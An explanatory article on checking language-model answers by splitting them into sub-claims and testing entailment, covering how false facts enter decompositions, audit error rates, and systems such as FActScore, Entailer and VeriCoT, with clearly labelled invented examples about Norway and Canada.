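# False facts in model-generated sub-claims and their effect on entailment-based answer checking

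## What does it mean to check an answer by breaking it into sub-claims?

Claim decomposition is a method of checking text written by a language model. It splits an answer into short statements, or sub-claims, judges each one separately and then combines the judgements. This helps because a long answer often mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. Researchers use the method to measure the factual accuracy of models and to decide whether to accept a proposed answer to a question. A language model usually does the splitting as well, and it can introduce errors, such as an outdated population figure for a country or membership of an organisation that the country never joined.

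A decomposer, usually a language model given an instruction and some worked examples, splits an answer into sub-claims, which are short statements that can be checked one at a time. Many papers call them atomic facts. A verifier, often another language model, judges each sub-claim, in most systems against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, a web search or a knowledge graph (a database of facts about how things relate to one another). An aggregation rule then combines the judgements into one verdict or score. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, find this sequence across a range of systems. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, describe methods that accept a claim only if every sub-claim passes, while Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, report the share that pass.

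Checking an answer sentence by sentence is often too coarse, because one sentence can contain both true and false information. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information in a ChatGPT sentence. Earlier evaluations had either added a label for partial support, which annotators may apply differently, or failed a whole passage over one wrong detail. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX. If a decomposer splits this claim into three, a page that mentions only his post as CEO supports that sub-claim and neither supports nor refutes the other two.

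Splitting an answer into sub-claims is harder than it looks. One answer in Wang and colleagues' work contains the sentence "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king". A checker could keep this whole or cut it in two, and they concede that the choice is subjective. If the decomposer cuts it, the second piece reads "It does not have a king", which nobody can check until something replaces "It". They allow either "Canada" or "Constitutional monarchy" as the replacement, although the first makes a claim about one country and the second about a form of government. The checker must then set aside opinions and other statements that need no checking, find evidence, and decide whether it supports the remaining claims.

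### Entailment and its three labels

To decide whether a page supports a sub-claim, a verifier checks whether the page's text entails it, meaning that the sub-claim must be true if the text is true. Researchers in this field apply the idea more loosely than a logician would. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, trained their annotators to look for conclusions that "a person would typically infer", a wording they took from earlier work.

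Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of labelling such a pair of texts. The text that the checker takes as given is the premise, and the statement under test is the hypothesis. Take the premise "Ottawa is the capital of Canada":

- Entailment: "Canada has a capital." The premise could not be true without this being true.
- Contradiction: "Toronto is the capital of Canada." Both cannot be true.
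- Neutral: "Ottawa has a university." This is true, but the premise gives no grounds for it.

Fact-checkers often use other words for much the same distinctions. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, evidence supports a claim when it entails the claim, refutes the claim when it states a clear opposite fact, and is irrelevant when it does not mention the matter. They note that annotators sometimes struggle to tell refuting evidence from irrelevant evidence.

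An NLI label describes only how the premise relates to the hypothesis. For example, given Toronto's location, the false premise "Toronto is the capital of Canada" entails "The capital of Canada is in Ontario", which is true because Ottawa is also in Ontario. It also entails "The capital of Canada lies on Lake Ontario", which is false. Both entailment labels would be correct. Because a valid inference from a false premise can lead to a true or a false conclusion, an entailment label is weak evidence for the conclusion until someone has established that the premise is true.

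### From a question and answer to a statement

NLI works on statements, but many answers are only a name, a date or a "yes", so they must first be combined with their questions to form statements. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, built systems that turn the question "Who called Taylor?" and the answer "Liz" into "Liz called Taylor". The passage that should contain the answer becomes the premise, and the new sentence becomes the hypothesis. If the answer is correct, the passage should entail the sentence.

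A program that converts a question and its answer into a statement can make errors that matter. Given "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and "Trader Joe's", it must attach "where" to "go" rather than "buy", and then supply a preposition that appears in neither text. When Demszky and colleagues paid people to write such statements by hand, they withheld the passage so that nobody would add information from it that the question did not support. But given "When did Johnson crash into the wall?", their trained model wrote that Johnson "shot into the wall halfway through the race". It had replaced "crash" with "shot", so the statement under test no longer matched the question. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) reports that conversion models often left the answer out of the statement when the question was long or its syntax complex.

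An NLI model can reject a correct answer even when the question and answer have been cleanly converted into a hypothesis. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, tested whether NLI could catch unreliable answers from question-answering systems. When asked who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*, the system correctly answered Ted Danson, and the hypothesis became "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place". The premise described Danson only as playing Michael, who introduces the heroine to a heaven-like utopia. It did not identify Michael as the bad guy, so the NLI model found no entailment. That was the correct NLI judgment because the premise did not contain enough to establish the answer, but a "not entailed" judgment does not mean that an answer is false.

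Sometimes a passage is neutral towards a wrong answer rather than contradicting it. A passage can also contradict a proposed answer without containing the right one. Demszky and colleagues imagine a text that says only "The score was negative" and a question about the exact score. The text contradicts the proposed answer "10" but does not give the score. For this reason, their automatic conversion distinguishes only entailment from non-entailment.

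### Restating an answer and proving it

Researchers use the word "decomposition" for two different tasks. A decomposer may split an answer into *extracted sub-claims*, each restating part of the answer, so that a verifier can check them one by one. Or it may produce *generated premises*, which are reasons the model supplies from its own knowledge and from which the answer would follow. An extracted sub-claim and a generated premise can look exactly alike.

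The line of work that began with *FActScore* extracts sub-claims from the answer being checked. Min and colleagues asked language models for short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, drafted a list of atomic facts from each biography, and human annotators revised the list. Other annotators then compared every relevant fact with English Wikipedia. An automated version uses a search step and language models instead. *OpenFActScore* (2025) divides the measure into the same two stages and calls them atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. The term "generation" is slightly misleading, because the decomposer should not invent anything.

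An extracted sub-claim should be faithful, meaning that it must state only what the answer states, mistakes included. Whether it is also factual, meaning true of the world, is a separate matter. Wanner and colleagues illustrate good and bad decompositions with a deliberately silly sentence, which describes the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage as a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A good decomposition must include "Charles Babbage was French". This sub-claim is false, because Babbage was English, but it is faithful, and it lets the verifier catch the error. One of their bad decompositions includes "Charles Babbage was an engineer". That is a fair description of a man who designed calculating machines, but it isn't in the sentence. The sub-claim is factual but not faithful, and it would earn the answer credit for a fact that the answer did not contain. Wanner and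 colleagues hold that judging truth is the verifier's job, not the decomposer's.

It is not always clear whether a sub-claim is faithful to the original sentence. Zheng and Lee show a decomposer splitting "Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost in all their international matches" into two sub-claims, one of which is "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team". They class this as an error that changes the original meaning. It seems a mild one, since the sentence assumes he has a team. It is less serious than inventing the claim that Babbage was a dancer, which appears in the same decomposition that calls him an engineer. Still, it gives the verifier an easy sub-claim to approve that the writer was not really asserting.

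A verifier also has no direct access to what is factual. Min and colleagues ask only whether a given knowledge source supports an atomic fact, and they deliberately avoid the word "true". Support and truth usually coincide, but their own data include an exception. A model wrote that the film *Kick* had brought the director Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut. Wikipedia's text supported this, but a table on Wikipedia listed a single award, and the researchers judged that the table was correct. Support and truth differ even more in fiction. "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", an example from Wanner and colleagues, is supported if the source is the stories but not if it is a register of London residents.

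Generated premises come from a different line of work, in which Dalvi and colleagues used *entailment trees* to explain how an answer follows from known facts. The root of each tree is a statement that combines the question and its answer. Below it are the premises that together entail it, and some of those are entailed by further premises below them. In one step, "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected" and "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" together entail that light reflects off a mirror. Their annotators built 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. About half needed only one or two steps, and the longest had 17.

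The premises in a tree like this have to be true, and they have to entail the conclusion. Comparing them with the answer for faithfulness would be the wrong test, because they are supposed to add information, such as a fact about reflective objects that neither the question nor the answer needs to mention. Dalvi and colleagues could largely assume their premises were true, because the bottom-level facts came from a curated collection of science knowledge or from the annotators. That assumption is less safe when a language model writes the premises from memory, as in Entailer, a later system that also relies on the model's own scores for whether its premises are true.

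If a decomposer faithfully extracts a false sub-claim from an answer, the answer contains an error, which is what the check is meant to find. When a model instead generates the false sub-claim as a premise, the error is in the argument, and the answer itself may be right or wrong. A decomposer can also introduce a false sub-claim by misrepresenting the answer. The check then counts the decomposer's mistake against the answer, which is why Wanner and colleagues warn against attributing every failed sub-claim to the model that wrote the text.

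### Two invented examples: Norway and Canada

Both examples below are made up, and both use generated premises.

Someone asks a model whether Norway has a vote in the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states vote on European laws. The model says yes. The statement to test is "Norway has a vote in the Council of the EU", and the decomposer offers two premises in its favour:

- Norway is a member of the EU.
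- Every member state of the EU has a vote in the Council.

Together the premises entail the statement, and a verifier that tests only for entailment will correctly report that they do. The premise about voting is true, but the one about membership is false, since Norwegian voters rejected joining in 1972 and again in 1994. The result is a *false acceptance*, in which the verifier accepts a wrong answer because the inference is valid, even though a premise is false.

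In the other example, the model correctly answers that Canada has more inhabitants than Poland. The decomposer then writes "Canada has 31 million inhabitants" and "Poland has 37 million inhabitants". These premises contradict the answer, so the verifier rejects it. The figure for Poland is fine, since Statistics Poland's *Poland in figures 2026* (2026) gives 37,333 thousand for 2025. The figure for Canada is badly out of date. Statistics Canada's estimate for 1 July 2026 was 41,798,407, according to The News International's *Canada sees slowest population growth in decades as migration trends shift* (2026). Statistics Canada (2026) marks its quarterly figures as preliminary, but no ordinary revision would close the gap of more than four million people between the two countries. The outdated figure therefore causes a *false rejection*, in which the verifier rejects a correct answer.

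The same false sentences would serve a different purpose if they were extracted from an answer. Suppose the model had answered, "Yes, Norway has a vote, because it is a member of the EU." A faithful decomposer must write "Norway is a member of the EU", and a verifier with a decent knowledge source will correctly reject it. Or suppose the answer had read, "Canada, with 31 million inhabitants, has more people than Poland." The decomposer has to keep the 31 million. If it wrote 41.8 million instead, the sub-claim would be factual, the verifier would pass it, and the reader would never learn that the answer contained a mistake.

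## How do false facts get into the sub-claims, and how often?

A decomposer that extracts sub-claims only needs to restate the answer it is given, whereas a model that generates premises has to recall facts, which can be wrong or out of date. Recalled facts appear to be wrong far more often than restated ones.

### Added facts and faulty inferences

A decomposer sometimes adds a detail that it learned in training. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example from an answer about astronomy, which mentions the Curiosity rover's landing on Mars and its advanced instruments. The extracted sub-claim is "NASA's Curiosity rover is equipped with advanced scientific instruments". Curiosity does belong to NASA, but that detail was not in the passage. If the decomposer had added the wrong space agency, the verifier would have rejected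 the sub-claim and marked the answer down for an error that the answer did not contain.

A decomposer can also draw a conclusion that the answer does not support. Another answer described the Eiffel Tower as the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair in Paris and added that some critics thought it ugly and out of keeping with the city. The decomposer merged these statements into a sub-claim about critics "present at the 1889 World's Fair", although the critics may never have attended. Metropolitansky and Larson report that outside knowledge and invalid inferences were the two most common causes of the unfaithful sub-claims they observed, but they give no count for either.

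### Context that lets a sub-claim stand alone

*Decontextualisation* makes a sub-claim understandable on its own, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a name or adding background from elsewhere in the answer. In a worked example, *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) replaces "He" in "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" with "Albert Einstein", whom the original sentence names. The system also checks that every name, date and number in the original sentence appears in at least one sub-claim. This check catches names that the decomposer drops but not names that it adds, so a sub-claim about the wrong person could still pass.

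Decomposers sometimes choose the wrong referent. One answer in Metropolitansky and Larson's data lists promising developments in medicine. Its entry on digital health names telemedicine, mobile health apps and wearable devices, then states that "these technologies" could make healthcare more affordable. The decomposer applied the phrase to the whole list, so its sub-claim credits brain mapping and immunotherapy, among others, with making healthcare more affordable. The answer did not claim this, and immunotherapy is often very expensive.

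Even when the decomposer identifies the right person, it may insert false context. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) discusses the sub-claim "He began his wrestling career", from a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. With context, it became "Fuerza Guerrera, also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, began his wrestling career". The added name belongs to a different wrestler, so the verifier accepted the short version and rejected the long one. The paper leaves open whether the false name came from the biography or from the decomposer. If it was in the biography, the verifier found a real mistake but attributed it to the wrong statement. If the decomposer added it, the biography lost credit for a true statement.

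The proposed remedy, DnDScore, gives the verifier the source document and both versions of the sub-claim. The verifier judges only the short version and uses the long one to work out who or what the short one is about. With this method, the verifier accepted the statement about Fuerza Guerrera's career. But the false name then goes unchecked unless another sub-claim states it.

Wanner and colleagues tested how adding context to sub-claims changes whether they are judged true, using biographies written by 12 language models. With FActScore's ordinary verifier, adding context changed the judgment from false to true for 16.25% of sub-claims and from true to false for 3.26%. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. For example, "She has appeared in several television series" was judged false until the decomposer replaced "She" with "Susan Sarandon".

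Context can also expose a false claim, so the 3.26% is not a rate of harmful insertions. "She wrote for the school's newspaper" passed in its short form but correctly failed once the decomposer had identified her as the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and the school as Wesleyan University. The experiment shows that context often changes the judgment, but it doesn't separate changes that corrected a verdict from changes that made it wrong.

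Sub-claims can also go wrong by leaving out context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares several decomposers on the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". One of them, RefChecker, reduces text to triples of subject, relation and object. It produces a triple stating only that France has a population of 64.5 million, and puts the year and the exclusion in separate triples. A verifier that finds a total including the overseas departments could reject the population triple, although the original sentence was accurate.

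Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes the verdict on a sub-claim. For each of 49,791 sub-claims, they had a model write a second version with as much context as possible, unless the first already had it all. They then searched the web for evidence on each version and compared the verdicts. The two versions received opposite verdicts in 11.5% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in the search results. The researchers also reviewed 80 of the fuller versions and found that three wrongly included outside details, such as a remark that fossil-fuel vehicles run on internal combustion engines. Still, the rate of opposite verdicts is much higher than most estimates of how often a decomposer invents something.

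### Misleading questions and misremembered premises

Some checkers turn an answer into questions, which can contain false assumptions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested methods in which a model converts each sub-claim into a question and answers it several times. The checker treats disagreement among the replies as a sign of error. For the sub-claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" This assumes she has only one profession, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A true sub-claim can therefore look doubtful because several different replies would be correct.

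A question may also presuppose something false. In the invented example about Norway's vote in the Council of the EU, a decomposer might generate the question "When did Norway join the EU?" If a model answers with a year, the answer wrongly implies that Norway is a member, and the decomposer may turn it into a new sub-claim. The question "Is Norway a member of the EU?" would at least allow the correct answer, which is no.

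Models can also generate false premises without any such prompting. The model has no text to copy, so it may recall a fact wrongly or recall one that is no longer true. For example, Canada had about 31 million inhabitants in 2001. A model could have learned that figure from pages that were accurate when they were written, but if it states the figure in the present tense without a date, the premise is false.

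### How often do extracted sub-claims misstate the answer?

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, by Wanner and colleagues, introduced DecompScore, an early measure that gives the average number of supported sub-claims per passage. It reuses FActScore's procedure but checks each sub-claim against the sentence it came from instead of against Wikipedia. On model-written biographies, the best decomposition method they tested scored 42.3 and the worst 20.0. The best method gave the decomposer examples that the researchers had split by hand, following Bertrand Russell's view that complex facts consist of simple ones about a thing's properties or its relations to other things.

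DecompScore counts the supported sub-claims a decomposer produces, so it doesn't measure the error rate. A decomposer that wrote 45 sub-claims and invented five would score 40, while one that wrote 32 faithful sub-claims would score 32. In the later DnDScore work, Wanner and colleagues reported the supported share instead. With the same hand-split examples, the decomposer produced an average of 43.48 sub-claims per biography, of which 95.69% were supported, leaving about two unsupported sub-claims in each. The decomposer was a version of GPT-3.5, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

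Metropolitansky and Larson ran a larger comparison on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, covering a wide range of topics. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to run four extraction methods:

- Claimify, their own method, skips sentences whose meaning it cannot settle from the context.
- VeriScore extracts only claims that it considers verifiable.
- SAFE extends FActScore's instructions and adds context in a separate step.
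- DnD, from the DnDScore work, splits the text and adds context in a single step.

GPT-4o also judged whether the original sentence, its context and the question together entailed each sub-claim.

| Method | Sub-claims judged | Not entailed | "Invalid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 3.4% | 2.25% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 10.9% | 0.77% |

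The last column reports sub-claims that Metropolitansky and Larson call invalid, meaning malformed rather than false. Examples are questions, bare references and fragments such as "Yashoda suggested the playfully". They removed these before testing for entailment. The third column measures faithfulness, but an error there is not always a false fact. For example, the sub-claim about NASA's rover was true, although the answer did not entail it.

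VeriScore's error rate is low partly because it leaves so much out. It extracted sub-claims from only 67.8% of the sentences in which human annotators had found a factual claim, compared with 93.9% for Claimify. DnD extracted sub-claims from 96.5% of all sentences, although the annotators found factual claims in only 63%. Some of DnD's errors may come from trying to find facts in advice and opinion, but that can't explain all of them, because SAFE extracted sub-claims from even more sentences and made far fewer errors.

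The judge, GPT-4o, was not precise enough to settle small differences between methods. When the researchers labelled 80 sub-claims themselves, their labels differed from GPT-4o's on five, or about 6%. That is higher than the error rate based on GPT-4o's labels for three of the four methods. GPT-4o had rejected two faithful sub-claims and accepted three unfaithful ones, which were about NASA's rover, the Eiffel Tower's critics and "these technologies".

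An older, specialised NLI model did worse. When it was given only the original sentence, its answers differed from the researchers' on 32 of the 80. For example, it failed to link "it" in "it was not implemented until 1998" to the programming language Plankalkül, which was named in the preceding sentence. When the researchers added the question and the context, the number of disagreements fell to 12, but the text was often too long for the model.

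Two smaller audits relied on human readers. In one, by Bouchard and colleagues, two of the researchers read 410 sub-claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had extracted from 15 answers. The answers were biographies and texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Only one sub-claim misstated the answer it came from. Another 13 were accurate but needed context to make sense, and Gemini had missed three claims.

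Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, examined 120 segments of answers to veterinary questions, most of them about a sentence long. They found problems in 11: five had sub-claims that slightly changed the meaning, three needed further splitting, two had an unresolved pronoun or similar reference, and one produced uninformative sub-claims. They found no hallucinations or omissions. Segments in their dataset yield about four sub-claims each, so if each faulty segment contained one bad sub-claim, about 2% of sub-claims would have had a problem. Correcting the 11 segments made little difference to their scores, but a slight change of meaning could still matter when a sub-claim states a drug dose.

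Both audits suggest that recent decomposers rarely invent facts, but the samples are small. One audit found no inventions in 120 segments, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The other found one error in 410 sub-claims, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.2%. This second limit is probably too low, because the sub-claims came from only 15 answers and errors may cluster within answers. In both audits, the researchers were also checking a step in their own system.

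### Do low error rates carry over to other subjects?

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that they may not. The researchers used one model, Qwen3.5, to run three decomposition methods on 157 biographies by ChatGPT and 200 answers by GPT-4 from a collection called LongFact. The LongFact answers cover subjects such as business, psychology and virology, and involve more abstract concepts. Two models then judged whether the text entailed each sub-claim, and the ranges below cover both judges.

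| Method | Not entailed, biographies | Not entailed, LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.4–0.9% | 1.5–2.0% |
| VeriScore | 0.4–0.9% | 3.0–4.3% |
| RefChecker | 0.5–0.8% | 7.1–9.4% |

The three methods have almost the same error rate on biographies. All three do worse on LongFact, where RefChecker's error rate is more than ten times higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that bare triples cannot express complex or abstract claims. Their method, TriQua, adds qualifiers to a triple, such as a date or an exclusion. VeriScore keeps such details within a sentence, but Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes added context with no basis in the text. VeriScore's error rate on LongFact amounts to about two unfaithful sub-claims per answer, compared with one for every five to eleven biographies.

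These figures are based on models' judgments, and Liu and colleagues use them to compare methods rather than as exact rates. But the decomposer and the judges were the same for both sets of texts, so the type of text is the most likely reason for the rise. DnD reports a similar pattern. The original sentence supported more than 96% of the sub-claims from biographies, but only 89.1% of those from Copilot's answers. The models and the judges also differed between those two tests, so the subject matter may explain only part of the gap.

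Medicine may be another hard case. Kartáč and colleagues report that a 2025 study, *MedScore*, found that FActScore produces many redundant, incomplete or hallucinated sub-claims from medical answers. Their own audit found no hallucinations in veterinary medicine, but it used a newer decomposer that also received earlier parts of the answer as context. Biographies are an easy case, because nearly every "he" or "she" refers to the subject of the article. Low error rates on biographies are therefore weak evidence about answers that discuss several people or compare countries.

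### How often are recalled facts wrong?

None of these audits covers generated premises, because each compares sub-claims with a text that the decomposer was meant to restate. The accuracy of models writing from memory is a rough substitute. Bouchard and colleagues asked five models to write biographies of 500 people and facts about 400 subjects in science and geography. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the texts into claims, set aside subjective ones and compared the rest with the relevant Wikipedia articles. It marked between 21% (GPT-4o) and 35% (GPT-4o mini) of the claims in each model's biographies as incorrect. For science and geography, the range was 26% to 32%, even though the researchers had chosen subjects with long Wikipedia articles.

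These figures probably overstate the share of false facts. The procedure compares a claim with a single article, so a true detail that the article omits can count as incorrect. The grader seems reasonably consistent, since GPT-4o agreed with it on 89% to 92% of claims when regrading samples of 400 from each of four models. But both graders can still wrongly mark the same true detail as incorrect because the article omits it.

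Error rates for biographies may also differ from those for premises. A biography usually includes many details about one person, some of them obscure, while a premise may be as familiar as the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, so premises could contain fewer errors. But a model may generate a premise to support an answer it has already given, which could make errors more likely when the answer is wrong. The figures also cover many kinds of claim, so they are not error rates for claims about populations or memberships. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

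Even with generous allowance for these problems, the difference in error rates between restating and recalling is large. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash misstated the answer in one of 410 sub-claims (0.2%) when decomposing it, but 28% of its claims failed a check against Wikipedia when it wrote biographies from memory. The first figure measures faithfulness to the answer and the second measures support from an outside source, but these are the standards that restated and recalled sub-claims respectively have to meet. Errors in generated premises are also harder to find because the premises can't be checked against the answer.

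## Why can an entailment check accept a false sub-claim?

An entailment check assumes that its premise is true. Whether it accepts a false sub-claim depends on what the verifier compares the sub-claim with, and on whether the sub-claim is the statement being tested or part of the premise.

### Three checks with one name

Papers on answer checking use "entailment" for three different comparisons.

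| Check | Text taken as given | Text under test | A false sub-claim passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The answer | Each extracted sub-claim | the answer contains the same mistake |
| Support | Evidence from a knowledge source | Each sub-claim | the evidence is wrong or out of date |
| Sufficiency | All the sub-claims together | The answer | the inference is valid |

Some systems require each sub-claim to be both faithful and supported. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), the original sentence must entail each sub-claim and the evidence must support it. The faithfulness requirement doesn't test whether a sub-claim is true, because a faithful sub-claim repeats the answer's mistakes.

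The support check can detect a false claim when the evidence contradicts it. For example, *Where is Synergy Indicated in the Norwegian Innovation System?* (2011) lists Norway among the few European countries outside the EU, which refutes the claim that Norway is a member. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests how much encyclopedic knowledge a model holds, lets its verifier label a claim refuted only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient", so that the verifier doesn't treat a lack of evidence as refutation.

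Even a verifier that follows this rule perfectly can accept a false sub-claim if its evidence is wrong or outdated. A page from 2001 that gives Canada's population as 31 million entails the outdated premise from the earlier example, so a verifier given only this page will accept it.

Generated premises usually go through the sufficiency check. In logic, an argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. A sufficiency check tests only validity, so it passes the earlier argument that Norway has a vote in the Council because it is an EU member and every member has one.

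Models do produce arguments with false premises that entail the conclusion. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a study of a method for making models more truthful, includes a reply that Turkey is in the EU because it belongs to NATO. The premise is true but does not entail the conclusion, so a sufficiency check would reject the argument. With the method switched on, the model instead said that Turkey had been an EU member since 1987. This premise is false, because Turkey only applied to join that year, but it entails the conclusion, so the check would accept the argument.

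A sufficiency check is more useful when the premises are true but the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. In an example from *Evaluating Consistency and Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT wrote that the European Economic Area consists of the EU member states plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and that Croatia is an EU member. It still denied that Croatia is in the Area, although these premises entail that it is.

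### Entailer: one score for truth and another for validity

An obvious remedy is to judge the premises as well as the inference. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) presents an early system that does this. Its accuracy is now only of historical interest, but its design clearly separates the two judgments.

Entailer turns each candidate answer into a hypothesis and looks for a proof of it. One language model with 11 billion parameters does three jobs:

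- It writes premises that might entail the hypothesis.
- It scores from 0 to 1 whether a statement is true.
- It scores from 0 to 1 whether the premises entail the hypothesis, whether or not they are true.

For the hypothesis "A paperclip is made of metal", the model wrote that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. It gave the claim about steel paperclips a truth score of 0.995 and the inference a validity score of 0.998. The score for a one-step proof is the product of all these scores:

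proof score = truth(premise 1) × … × truth(premise n) × validity(premises → hypothesis)

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a single doubtful premise can give the whole proof a low score. In the Norway argument, with invented scores, the premise about voting might get 0.98 and the inference a validity score of 0.99, regardless of how the model scores Norway's membership. The proof then scores about 0.05 if the model gives membership a truth score of 0.05, but 0.92 if it wrongly gives membership 0.95.

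In its most thorough setting, Entailer tries six sets of premises for the hypothesis and keeps the best. It then tries to prove those premises, going at most three steps deep. Each statement's score is the higher of its direct truth score and the score of its best proof, and Entailer discards any proof that does not raise the score. Entailer stops at statements its own model already scores highly, whereas earlier systems stopped at facts that someone had supplied.

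To learn what bad proofs look like, the model needed examples, and the entailment trees of Dalvi and colleagues were all good ones. Tafjord and colleagues therefore had an earlier version of the model argue for the wrong options in 1,313 multiple-choice science questions. It produced 3,939 proofs. One of their examples argues that a rabbit has six legs:

- A rabbit is an animal.
- Animals have six legs.

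The inference is valid, but the second premise is false. Other proofs had true premises and an invalid inference, or a false premise and an invalid inference. Crowdworkers labelled the premises and the inference separately in 3,673 of the proofs, marking each as true, false or unclear. Three people labelled each proof, and three more labelled it if there was no majority. This produced 7,013 labelled premises for training the truth score and 3,391 labelled inferences for training the validity score.

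Entailer answered 75.2% of 500 school science questions from OpenBookQA correctly when it had to give a proof, the same as when the model scored the answers directly. Human readers judged about 90% of a sample of premises correct and only one definitely incorrect. The sample contained only proofs of correct answers, so it doesn't show how often premises are false in proofs of wrong answers.

Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong but direct scoring got right. They attributed 33% of the errors to a false premise, 47% to faulty reasoning and the rest to a flawed question. In one case, Entailer inferred that desert plants grow closer together from the premise that a shortage of water forces them to. The conclusion followed from the premise, but the premise was false and its truth score was too high for Entailer to reject it.

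The main limit of the design is that the same model writes a premise and scores its truth. If it has wrongly learned that Norway is in the EU, that error may lead it both to write the premise and to give it a high score. Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's proofs "truthful" in the sense that they reflect what the model itself accepts as true. A proof that rests on "Copper is magnetic", a statement from an imagined dialogue in their paper, would count as truthful if the model accepted it.

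The truth score is partly independent of the model that writes the premises, because people decided which training premises were true. But their labels cover school science, so they are unlikely to help correct a model's errors about the EU.

### Grading a decomposition as an argument

Annotators often disagree about whether premises entail a conclusion, partly because they differ on how much an argument may leave unsaid. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, replaced the yes-or-no question with several narrower ones. They borrowed three criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, and added redundancy. Annotators score each from 1 to 5:

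- **Relevance:** whether the truth of a premise makes a difference to the conclusion.
- **Acceptability:** whether a premise is true, or at least one that the audience would accept.
- **Sufficiency:** whether the premises supply all the grounds needed to believe the conclusion.
- **Redundancy:** whether a premise repeats what the other premises already contribute.

A decomposition passes if its sufficiency score is 4 or 5. Sufficiency here is stricter than in a plain entailment check because the score also reflects the other criteria. With detailed instructions, pairs of annotators agreed on 79% of items before discussing them, compared with 70% for the Entailer labels. Some of the improvement may be because the annotators were four of the paper's authors rather than crowdworkers.

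Weir and colleagues graded about 1,000 decompositions that GPT-4 and ChatGPT generated, and only 27% passed. Almost half contained an irrelevant premise and 36% a redundant one. Of the decompositions that annotators rated for factuality, 28% had at least one non-factual premise. The models date from 2023, so newer ones may well do better.

The annotators rated factuality for science questions but not for questions from HotpotQA, which combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. They skipped these because facts such as an actor's year of birth seemed too obscure for a reader to judge. No decomposition of a wrong answer passed for the science questions, but some passed for HotpotQA because their premises, if true, would have entailed the wrong answer. The Norway example has the same problem, which here appears in data that experts had graded carefully, although the two sets of questions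 also differ in other ways.

The task is hard for automatic graders. Weir and colleagues scored them out of 100 with a measure that penalizes false acceptances more than false rejections. GPT-4 with their instructions scored 59 on science and 53 on HotpotQA, and Entailer's model scored 48 and 38. A much smaller model trained on GPT-4's grades scored highest, at 66 and 56. When the researchers used their trained graders to filter premises in a question-answering system, the system's accuracy on one set of science questions rose from 72.8% to 79.2%.

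### VeriCoT: validity by solver, premises by judge

A logic program can judge validity on its own. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses one to check chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A solver, which is an ordinary program rather than a language model, then determines whether the step follows from what the system has already accepted.

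In one of their examples, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The reasoning includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", which does not strictly follow from his year of birth. A language model proposes a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the solver confirms that the step now follows. A later step depends on the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, which the model finds in the document supplied with the question.

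If every step passes, VeriCoT lists the premises the reasoning depends on and marks each as coming from the supplied text or from common sense. If a step fails, VeriCoT reports whether the step is unsupported, contradicts something already accepted, or cannot be translated into logic.

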